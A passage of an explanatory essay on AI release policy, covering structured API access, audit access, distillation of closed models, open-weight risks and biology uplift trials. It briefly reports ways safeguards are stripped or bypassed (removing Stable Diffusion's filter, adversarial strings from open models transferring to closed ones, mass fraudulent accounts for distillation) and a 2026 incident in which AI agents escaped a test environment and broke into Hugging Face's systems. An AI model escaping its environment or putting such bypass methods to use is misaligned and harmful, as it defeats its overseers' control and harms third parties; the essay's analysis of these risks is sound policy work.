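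A commercial embargo may incidentally delay some misuse. Shevlane had suggested that a laboratory could delay all its papers by a year for safety, and DeepMind's embargo lasts six months. But a company that selects papers by their commercial value will hold back a harmless way of making models cheaper, and may publish a dangerous method that no competitor wants. Suppressing an unflattering comparison does not improve security, and it deprives customers of useful information.

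Companies can also be slow to publish safety information about models that people are already using. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" and published its model card, a document describing a model and its testing, three weeks later. In August, British lawmakers complained that the six-page card gave no substantive detail about outside testing and accused the company of breaking a promise to governments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

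## The GPT-3 API and the proposal for structured access

On 11 June 2020, almost a year before the Partnership on AI published its recommendations, OpenAI began offering its new language model GPT-3 through an API. Customers could send text to the model and receive a continuation, but OpenAI did not release the weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted this with GPT-2, which the company had withheld for fear of misuse.

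OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open source. Selling access would help pay for its research. GPT-3 was so large and expensive to run that few organisations except big companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could afford an API. An API also let OpenAI respond to misuse by narrowing or withdrawing access. Because the commercial and safety reasons both favoured an API, outsiders could not tell from the decision how much weight OpenAI gave to each.

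OpenAI first offered the GPT-3 API in a private trial. Customers had to pass a review before launching a product built on GPT-3. OpenAI asked who would use the product, how open-ended it was and how the customer would handle misuse. It worried most about products that would let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject, and preferred designs that kept a person involved, limited the length of the text or restricted the topic. It said it would cut off customers whose products caused harm such as harassment, spam or deliberate deception.

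Shevlane later built a general proposal on this kind of arrangement, which Brundage and colleagues had called central access licensing.

### A model as information and as a tool

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) pointed out that a model's weights are both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share the weights as a file, and they can also run them on a suitable computer to do useful work, such as finishing an essay or sorting social media posts by political opinion. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms of a building.

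Shevlane called this structured access. The developer controls how people use the model, which should prevent both intentional and unintentional harmful use, and should stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the restrictions. Some biology laboratories already work in a similar way. They make DNA to order and screen each order for safety, but keep the machine themselves.

Developers can provide structured access without an API. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists predictions of coronavirus protein structures from its AlphaFold 2 model before it had built an interface for them to use the model themselves.

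### Two kinds of control

Use controls limit who may use a model and for what. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer might not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. It could remove medical text from the training data, but that would make the model worse at medical topics for every user. It could instead vet users and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. Google used both kinds of control in an image recognition service. The software could recognise only a particular set of celebrities, and Google offered this feature only to some customers.

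These controls fail if users can obtain a copy of the model. If the developer in the medical example published the model's weights and training code, anyone could train the model further on medical text, or repeat the original training with that text included. Shevlane therefore argued that developers need controls on modification and reproduction to protect their controls on use.

| Use control | Type | How someone with the weights can avoid it |
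|---|---|---|
| Leave dangerous material out of the training data | Software | Train the model further on that material |
| Filter the model's answers | Software | Run the model without the filter |
| Vet users | Procedure | Get a copy from an approved user |
| Forbid some uses and monitor requests | Procedure | Run the model privately |

Developers sometimes have to put a model on the user's hardware. A self-driving car, for instance, cannot depend on an internet connection. Shevlane described three experimental ways to protect such models. Developers can distribute a smaller, simpler copy that hides the structure of the original and is harder to fine-tune. They can also add weights that make the model perform badly if anyone changes them, or encrypt the model so that it works well only with a secret key. Shevlane thought it would be difficult to protect models in these ways and preferred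 to keep them on the developer's servers.

Under structured access, the developer can also change its rules as it learns more. Shevlane saw this as a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that by the time people understand a technology's effects, they can no longer reverse them.

### The limits of selective disclosure

Microsoft researchers tried a different precaution in 2019 with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive or biased. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Anyone who found a substitute online could use the chatbot without restriction, including to generate the offensive answers. Shevlane acknowledged that people determined enough to look for the code might be more responsible on average, but thought this was a very imprecise and insecure way to control use.

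Shevlane argued that selective disclosure generally works well for facts but not for knowledge of how to do something. A country can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other facts secret. Practical knowledge is harder to divide this way because the same knowledge usually has both good and bad uses, and anyone with enough of it to use the technology at all can use it for anything.

Shevlane classed the staged release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure, not structured access. The smaller versions were worse at writing propaganda because they were worse at writing in general, and users could freely modify them.

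This argument shows that selective disclosure can't separate good uses from bad ones, but it can still delay people. Shevlane and Dafoe had argued two years earlier that withholding weights hinders those who can't afford to train their own model. Withholding the DialoGPT code achieved very little because substitutes were easy to find, but the weights of an expensive model are much harder to replace.

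### A chatbot limited to mathematics

Shevlane used the example of a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions to show how the controls could work together. OpenAI did not want customers to build chatbots that would discuss any topic, but its guidance suggested it would probably approve one restricted to mathematics.

A company that wants to sell such a chatbot to schools doesn't have to retrain GPT-3. Its software adds each pupil's question to the end of a fixed text containing sample questions and answers. In one sample, the question is what the longest side of a right triangle is called, and the answer is the hypotenuse. In another, the question is who was the Democratic candidate in the 1996 US presidential election, and the answer is an apology explaining that the chatbot only deals with mathematics. GPT-3 continues the text with a reply to the pupil's question, using the samples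 as a guide to how to answer and when to decline.

The review before launch lets OpenAI check the company's plan, and the fixed text keeps the chatbot on its subject. The company can edit this text, though the pupils can't, and OpenAI can see what the company's software sends. If the company removed the sample refusal and began selling a general chatbot, OpenAI could notice and close the company's account.

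If the company had its own copy of the weights, it could use the same fixed text, and an honest company would. But it could also delete the text the next day without OpenAI finding out. A few sample questions can work as a control only because every request goes through OpenAI's computers.

Even then, the control is imperfect. Shevlane expressed only a "hope" that GPT-3 would learn from the samples to refuse other subjects, and a pupil might disguise a political question as a mathematical one. A reader commenting on apc's post about the proposal warned that thorough monitoring could take a lot of labour, and that people with forbidden purposes have a reason to hide them. Mathematics is also an easy case, because a reviewer can usually recognise an unrelated question. A rule against disinformation is harder to enforce, since an honest campaigner and a propagandist may ask for much the same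 article.

A provider can relax its rules as well as tighten them. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that will discuss almost anything. OpenAI had previously discouraged its customers from building that kind of product.

### Does API access concentrate power?

Brundage and colleagues had warned that central access would give the provider a lot of power. Shevlane accepted that people might not trust developers to decide who can use which capabilities, particularly when the developers profit from selling them. He suggested that governments could set rules for access, much as they forbid shops from selling alcohol to children, or that developers could hand some decisions to a neutral third party.

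Shevlane also doubted that publishing a model spreads power, drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to distinguish the freedom to do something from power over what other people do. Someone who downloads a face recognition model is free to use it but has no say in whether a neighbour, an employer or the police may use it too. People who want to "democratise" AI may mean that everyone should be able to use it, or that everyone should have a say in how it is used. Open release lets everyone use a model, but it can undermine their say in how it is used, because a community can hardly enforce rules about a file that anyone can download.

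Making a technology widely available also doesn't necessarily help the weakest people most. Shevlane compared AI with handcuffs, which mainly help the police no matter how many people own a pair, because the police have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee who has access to surveillance software still can't use it on their boss.

The distinction between freedom and power is sound, but it is also an argument against API access. GPT-3's customers had no formal say in how others used the model, and less freedom to use it themselves than an open release would have given them. Shevlane acknowledged that structured access distributes the developer's power only as part of a wider system of governance.

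The reply also leaves out protection from the developer, one of the main attractions of open weights. A company with its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise its prices, change its rules or close the account. Handcuffs are a better comparison for surveillance software than for a text generator, which an employee can use as easily as an employer.

Two later decisions show how much power a provider can have over who uses its models. In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. By then OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API, and it alone decided who would get which kind of access. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national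 security as the reason. There may be good arguments for this policy, but it means that a private company decides whether a whole country can buy its product.

### What outside researchers can study

Shevlane hoped that structured access would give researchers some of the benefits of open source. For example, they might send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals and receive the results without seeing the weights. OpenAI already had an academic access programme in 2020, but it accepted very few of the tens of thousands who applied and prioritised research on fairness.

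*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined how limited access affected research. It analysed 66 papers on AI safety, 37 from companies and 18 from universities. In 26 of the company papers, the researchers studied models built by their own organisation. Academics mostly used open-source models. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works internally, relied on an API alone.

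Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all of them academics, said that access could determine which projects they pursued, and eight complained that APIs came with too little information about the model. In one published paper, a researcher explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had used a particular kind of training with human feedback, which later turned out to be wrong. Research that only measures what a model can do suffered less, because it may need only the model's answers.

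Bucknall and Trager proposed "research APIs" for trusted researchers, which would provide more information about a model's training and the probabilities behind its answers. They would also keep old versions of a model available so that others could repeat experiments, and offer fine-tuning and sets of related models for comparison.

Auditors, who check a model for risks on behalf of others, face similar limits. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguished several kinds of access.

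| Access | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to queries |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words |
| De facto white-box | All the internals, through tests run on the developer's servers, without a copy of the weights |
| White-box | The weights and all the model's internal workings, with the ability to fine-tune it |
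| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results |

An auditor who can only send queries may find a fault but cannot rule one out. Suppose the auditor is checking whether a model slants its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. A thousand even-handed answers would be encouraging, but the next one might be slanted. An auditor who could also examine the model's internals, and found no trace of the user's politics there, would have stronger evidence that the model was not slanting its answers. Fine-tuning can also reveal harmful abilities that don't normally show in a model's answers.

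Casper and colleagues argued that developers could allow such tests without releasing model weights. Auditors could run them remotely or in a secure room at the company, just as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts could require the auditors to keep information confidential.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least include the ability to query the model, because the answers are direct evidence of how the system behaves and queries expose less of the developer's technology than deeper access would. This is compatible with the case for deeper access, since an audit may need more than queries.

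How much access an auditor needs seems to depend on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their queries, computing power and access to the audited model's internals. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals when measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer for the model's real one. It also helped detect lies by language models, although most of the benefit came from the first internal layer the auditor could see. The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

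Outside researchers can now get cheaper use of leading models more easily than they can examine the models' internals. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, found ten access programmes for academics that were open or due to reopen in September 2026. Six came from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Six of the ten gave researchers credits to spend on AI services or computing, and two gave them user accounts. Anthropic had announced 10,000 free or discounted accounts for scientific groups. Credits and accounts make ordinary use cheaper, but do not by themselves let researchers see inside a model.

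Even a researcher who receives an award may be unable to use it. Lavinda, a chemist, obtained 25 accounts for a research team and asked the university for permission to use them, as its rules required. After 18 days, the university had issued a ticket but given no substantive answer. This is a single case, but most of the ten programmes did not make clear whether a researcher could start work without such approval.

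Outside investigators had little freedom even after a serious incident in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Developers have legitimate secrets to protect, but these limits let OpenAI largely decide what the public could learn about its own failure.

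The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns of a growing "model access gap" between a company's own staff and everyone else working on safety. Deeper access would help close the gap, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to provide it without making models easier to steal or misuse as an unsolved problem.

### The shared hub and public standards

Running an API safely takes money and staff, which a university laboratory may not have. Shevlane suggested a shared hub that would host models from many developers, much as Hugging Face hosts models for download. The hub would employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities, using common standards.

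No such hub has emerged for the leading closed models. Each company still sets its own terms, including when it limits a model to vetted security users. Four of the programmes in Lavinda's study came from universities, a consortium or a public agency. They distribute credits and computing time but do not make access decisions on behalf of developers.

Governments have set only partial standards. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators adequate resources. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". But Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury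 and catastrophic risk, so it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

Some of the remaining work concerns security. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British think tank RUSI, recommends that developers not let security concerns get in the way of safety-critical evaluations. These measures could make models easier to inspect. But Shevlane's reply about concentrated power most needed a public standard for which capabilities a company may offer to whom, and none of these measures provides one.

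### Misuse and copying

API providers have found many cases of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda. The people behind them ranged from suspected state-sponsored groups to politically motivated individuals. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators close the accounts involved in such activity and use what they have learned to improve the safeguards.

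This is the kind of response Shevlane had in mind. But closing an account doesn't undo the harm its owner has already caused. The report covers only the most notable cases of misuse that Anthropic detected, so it can't show how much went unnoticed.

Copying weakens structured access more fundamentally. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distill a company's model without permission. The competitor then has a model with some of the same abilities, and the original developer can't control who uses it. Shevlane identified this risk in 2022 and suggested limiting how many requests each user could make.

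Limits on individual users have not been enough. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so even a fairly strict limit on each account might have made little difference.

In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including those three, of copying American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that distillation is at the core of these companies' AI development and the Chinese government probably knew about it. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that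 China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. The accusations come from a competitor and a rival government. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the accusations do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to copying.

Distillation on this scale mostly helps organisations that can already train large models, so it helps a lone criminal less than leaked weights would. But Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If an organisation publishes the weights of its copy, people who couldn't have made the copy themselves can use it, and neither developer can withdraw it.

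Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have since cut the data collected by copiers by around 90 to 99%. A campaign of 16 million exchanges, if cut by 99%, would still collect 160,000, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The new defences also cannot recover what copiers collected earlier.

They may also make research harder. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic achieved part of the reduction by restricting access to Claude's reasoning. Safety researchers also want to study that reasoning. The three US agencies advise companies that suspect copying to subtly alter their models' answers. An academic who sends thousands of similar questions could easily look like a copier, and might unknowingly publish results based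 on the altered answers.

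## Llama and the marginal-risk framework of 2024

Structured access works only while developers keep model weights private, and in 2023 Meta made open weights central to the debate. Early that year it offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Someone leaked them within about a week. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had released the model. In July Meta released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to the public. The licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited using Llama 2's output to train other language models.

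Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the largest Llama 2 model had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Anyone who downloaded it could run it on rented processors for about $4 an hour. OpenAI could delay the spread of GPT-2 only briefly because two students could copy it cheaply, but most Llama 2 users could never have built the model that Meta was giving away.

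### The case for holding some models back

Seger and colleagues, many of them at GovAI, accepted that open source had so far done more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. But they worried that the next generation might help someone without expert training make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They argued that some of these models would be too dangerous to publish, at least until society had better defences.

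They used Shevlane and Dafoe's test of whether publication helps attackers or defenders, and reached the same tentative conclusion, that open AI favours attackers more than open software does. One reason was that users can easily remove safeguards. For example, deleting a single line of code turns off the safety filter in Stable Diffusion.

Open weights can also help people attack models whose weights are private. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, to calculate strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The same method then worked against GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

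Fixing a published model is harder than fixing ordinary software, partly because users have less reason to install the fix. A software update usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update for an AI model often removes an ability, and users who want that ability will keep the old version.

Seger and colleagues then took three common reasons for publishing weights and looked for safer ways to achieve the same goals.

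| Goal | How much open weights help | Proposed alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on models | A lot with complex safety problems, less with simple bugs | Independent auditors, staged release through an API, rewards for reporting dangerous behaviour |
| Faster progress | Most with new applications, least with building more capable models | Research APIs, downloads for vetted partners |
| Wider control over AI | They give other developers more influence, but the public little say over how AI is governed | Public deliberation, democratically chosen boards, regulation |

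Staged release through an API would also give the developer evidence about whether to publish the weights later. If the developer had to add many new safeguards between stages, that would be a strong sign that people would misuse an open version, because they could remove all those safeguards.

Seger and colleagues acknowledged that the alternatives also have weaknesses. OpenAI had offered prizes of $20,000 in API credits for reports about ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 submissions but learned of few problems its own testers had missed. A company that chooses its own auditors may choose friendly ones. Seger and colleagues therefore suggested that an independent body should decide which researchers get access, much as Shevlane had suggested a shared hub.

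They recommended that before publishing any highly capable model, developers assess its risks, including what someone could make it do with further training. They did not expect every developer to do this voluntarily, and wanted governments to enforce the assessments where the stakes were high enough, for example through licensing, liability or fines.

### Five properties of open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave a more favourable account of open weights. Its 25 authors came mainly from Princeton, Stanford and other research institutions, but some worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Two months earlier, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) had called for more attention to marginal risk.

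Kapoor and colleagues began with five ways in which open models differ from closed ones:

- More people can get them, since a developer can hardly enforce restrictions on who downloads the weights.
- Users can customise them more freely, for example by fine-tuning them or shrinking them to run on cheaper machines.
- Users can run them on their own hardware without sending data to anyone.
- The developer cannot take them back.
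- The developer cannot see how people use them, although a company that hosts the model for others may be able to.

The same property of an open model can be both useful and dangerous. Developers have customised open models to serve Thai speakers better, and others have customised them to remove safeguards. People can also run these models privately, which protects patients' records but also hides fraudsters' requests.

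Kapoor and colleagues argued that open models let more people decide what a model may say. Open models also help science, because researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. Some research needs a model without safety filters. One team, for example, simulated toxic behaviour in online communities, which most closed models would have refused to imitate.

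Another benefit of open models is that customised versions may behave more differently from one another and so fail less often in the same way. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw can affect them all, much as the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, disclosed in 2018, affected a wide range of computers.

These benefits have limits. Researchers who want to trace a model's biases back to their source need the training data as well as the weights. Open developers usually don't see their users' conversations, which closed developers can use to improve their models. Open weights also do little to reduce dependence on the few companies that supply advanced chips. The evidence for open weights was thin too. Kapoor and colleagues noted that nobody had properly measured the economic benefits, and they asked competition regulators to do so.

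### Six steps, applied to fake intimate images

To assess the risks, Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security in which analysts specify who might attack a system and how. They divided the assessment of each kind of misuse into six steps. One example of misuse they gave was sexual images of real people, altered or generated without the person's consent.

1. **Identify the threat.** The people who make these images are typically individuals or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram. Their victims include people they know as well as public figures.
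2. **Describe the risk without open models.** People had long made such images with Photoshop, and later with simple face-swapping software. One automated service on Telegram produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** The software had already spread too widely to control, but social media companies could remove the images. A non-profit project, Stop NCII, coordinates removals across platforms.
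4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the result, other people need far less skill than they would with Photoshop. Closed services can block such requests, while users of open models can easily get around the safeguards. Several real incidents had already harmed people.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.** Popular image models run on an iPhone or a laptop, so preventing their spread is no longer feasible. Websites can still remove versions made for this purpose, and governments can penalise people who share the images, though anonymous and encrypted channels make such laws harder to enforce.
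6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing those already released. Images removed from large platforms may reappear on smaller ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models had added considerably to this kind of abuse and that good defences would be hard to find. Their analysis also suggests which defences might work. A law against new image models would leave the old ones in circulation, but removing specially adapted models and the abusive images could still protect some victims.

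By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low in their second example, automated searches for software flaws. Hackers and security teams had used automated tools to find flaws for years. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to do so, and when they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty piece of code, both spotted the flaw. A closed service would also struggle to tell a criminal's request from a programmer's.

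In the sixth step, they stated the three assumptions behind this judgement: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that defenders would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. AI has since become much better at hacking, so the finding of low risk may not hold for current models. The method still works, because a reader can see which assumptions to check again.

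### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked how fully each study covered the six steps. They chose Seger and colleagues' paper for cyberattacks and Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper on release practices for voice cloning.

| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
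|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological attacks | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Fake intimate images | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
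| Child sexual abuse images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the seven studies gave no evidence of marginal risk. The study of disinformation, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone or that writing was a large part of a campaign's cost. Someone running a campaign also has to maintain fake accounts and keep social media companies from closing them.

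The only complete study was about child sexual abuse images. It found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums it examined, but most of the generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion. It also described specific new harms, including more work for investigators, who have to determine which images show real children in danger.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. This does not mean that the risk is low. "Marginal" here means additional, and an additional risk can be large. They also said that a study could be incomplete without being flawed.

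The scores are a fair guide to what these seven papers had established, but a weaker one to the whole field. Kapoor and colleagues assessed only one study of each kind of misuse, and they did not require the studies they included to compare open models with anything. Seger and colleagues had discussed cyberattacks briefly in a paper about many other risks, so their omission of several steps is unsurprising.

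### The choice of baseline

Suppose that out of 100 attempts at some crime, an average of 2 succeed without AI, 2.5 when criminals can use closed models, and 3 when they can use a new open model. The marginal risk of publishing the open model depends on the baseline: it is 1 extra success per 100 attempts compared with no AI, but 0.5 compared with closed models.

| Baseline | Successes per 100 attempts | Marginal risk of the new open model |
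|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 1 |
| Closed models | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| An equally capable open model is already public | 3 | 0 |

Using the same table, a critic can correctly say that the open model has raised the number of successes by half, and its developer can correctly say that publishing the weights raised it by a fifth, or not at all if a similar model was already public. The critic's comparison is useful for deciding how much society should spend on defences against AI, while the developer's is useful for choosing between an API and open weights.

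The table also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the open model encouraged 150 people to try instead of 100, and 3% of them succeeded, there would be 4.5 successes, and the marginal risk compared with no AI would be 2.5 instead of 1. Studies that give volunteers a task can measure a change in the success rate, but not how many more people would try. New defences could also offset the added risk. If the police responded to the open model with a measure that stopped one of the 3 successful crimes, the total would return to 2.

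Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that the closed models used as a baseline are safe. Users can jailbreak closed models, and some companies let customers fine-tune them, which can weaken their safeguards. An open release adds less risk relative to a poorly protected closed model, so a developer could make its open model look safer by choosing such a competitor for the comparison.

Companies still use several baselines. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. The second baseline can rise with each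 release.

Marginal risk also differs from the marginal capability increase that the Partnership on AI asked authors to discuss in 2021, because it depends on defences and access as well as capability. Publishing the weights of a model no more capable than an existing closed service may add risk even though it adds no new capability. Conversely, a model that writes much better scam emails may add little risk if spam filters catch them as easily as the old ones.

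### Biology experiments in 2024

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly in biology, and two of the first substantial experiments appeared in January 2024. In one, RAND, an American research organisation, asked teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others could also use one of two language models. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly lower.

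OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the rest could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that would answer dangerous questions. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

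Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as evidence that language models did not significantly increase access to dangerous information, and added that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's and nobody in either study had to carry out a plan in a laboratory.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. This result did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do the practical work.

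### Newer trials, on computers and in a laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, were randomly assigned to one condition or the other. Everyone could use the internet, and the most demanding tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

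Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets where Zhang and colleagues had expert results, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so participants were not getting all the help they could from them. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

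The laboratory results were much less dramatic. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

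Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The graders did not know which group each participant was in.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
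| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with plausible values from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Active Site, which ran the trial, likewise describes a positive but statistically insignificant trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

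AI helped least with a task that required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA, because the models often suggested the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner things that are hard to learn from written advice.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence that they made no difference. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The two 2026 studies are compatible, since a person can answer questions about an experiment correctly and still fail to carry it out.

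Neither trial compared open models with closed ones. Both measured something like the difference between no AI and closed models, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs to know what an open model would add to what closed models already provide. A trial could measure this by giving a third group an open model without safeguards. The added effect might be small if most users can already get sensitive answers from closed services, as Zhang and colleagues' participants reported. It would grow as closed services became better protected.

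Both trials also excluded experienced biologists from the groups that received AI. Experts have fewer obstacles to overcome, so less help might be enough to make them dangerous. Neither trial can set an upper limit on what people could do with the more capable models of late 2026.

Such trials can still influence a release. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's internal tests found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Earlier studies of this kind were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

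### Who has to produce the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement by January 2025 that marginal risk was the right measure for decisions about openness. But this agreement does not settle what a developer should do when evidence about marginal risk is missing, as it was for most kinds of misuse in 2024.

Kapoor and colleagues asked researchers who study AI risks to find better evidence, and thought policymakers could consider further measures if that evidence showed a significant marginal risk. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Seger and colleagues put more of that burden on developers. They thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous, and wanted each developer to assess its model before publishing it. The two papers could therefore lead to opposite decisions about the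 same model from the same incomplete evidence.

One practical reason for Kapoor and colleagues' position was that some proposed laws would have made developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Developers of open models can hardly comply, because they cannot see or stop that use. Such a law might therefore end open releases without anyone having shown that they were harmful.

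This is a good argument against unlimited liability, but a weaker one against testing before release. The developer can test the model while its release plans can still change, whereas outsiders can usually study an open model only once it is public. It seems reasonable to expect a developer to look for serious risks, although no developer can prove that a model will never cause harm.

Another objection is that marginal risk excuses a developer for doing what others are already doing, because the test counts an equivalent public model in favour of release. Shevlane and Dafoe had wanted researchers to disregard this excuse. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that identifying a need for coordination does not bring it about.

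### Rare disasters and permanent releases

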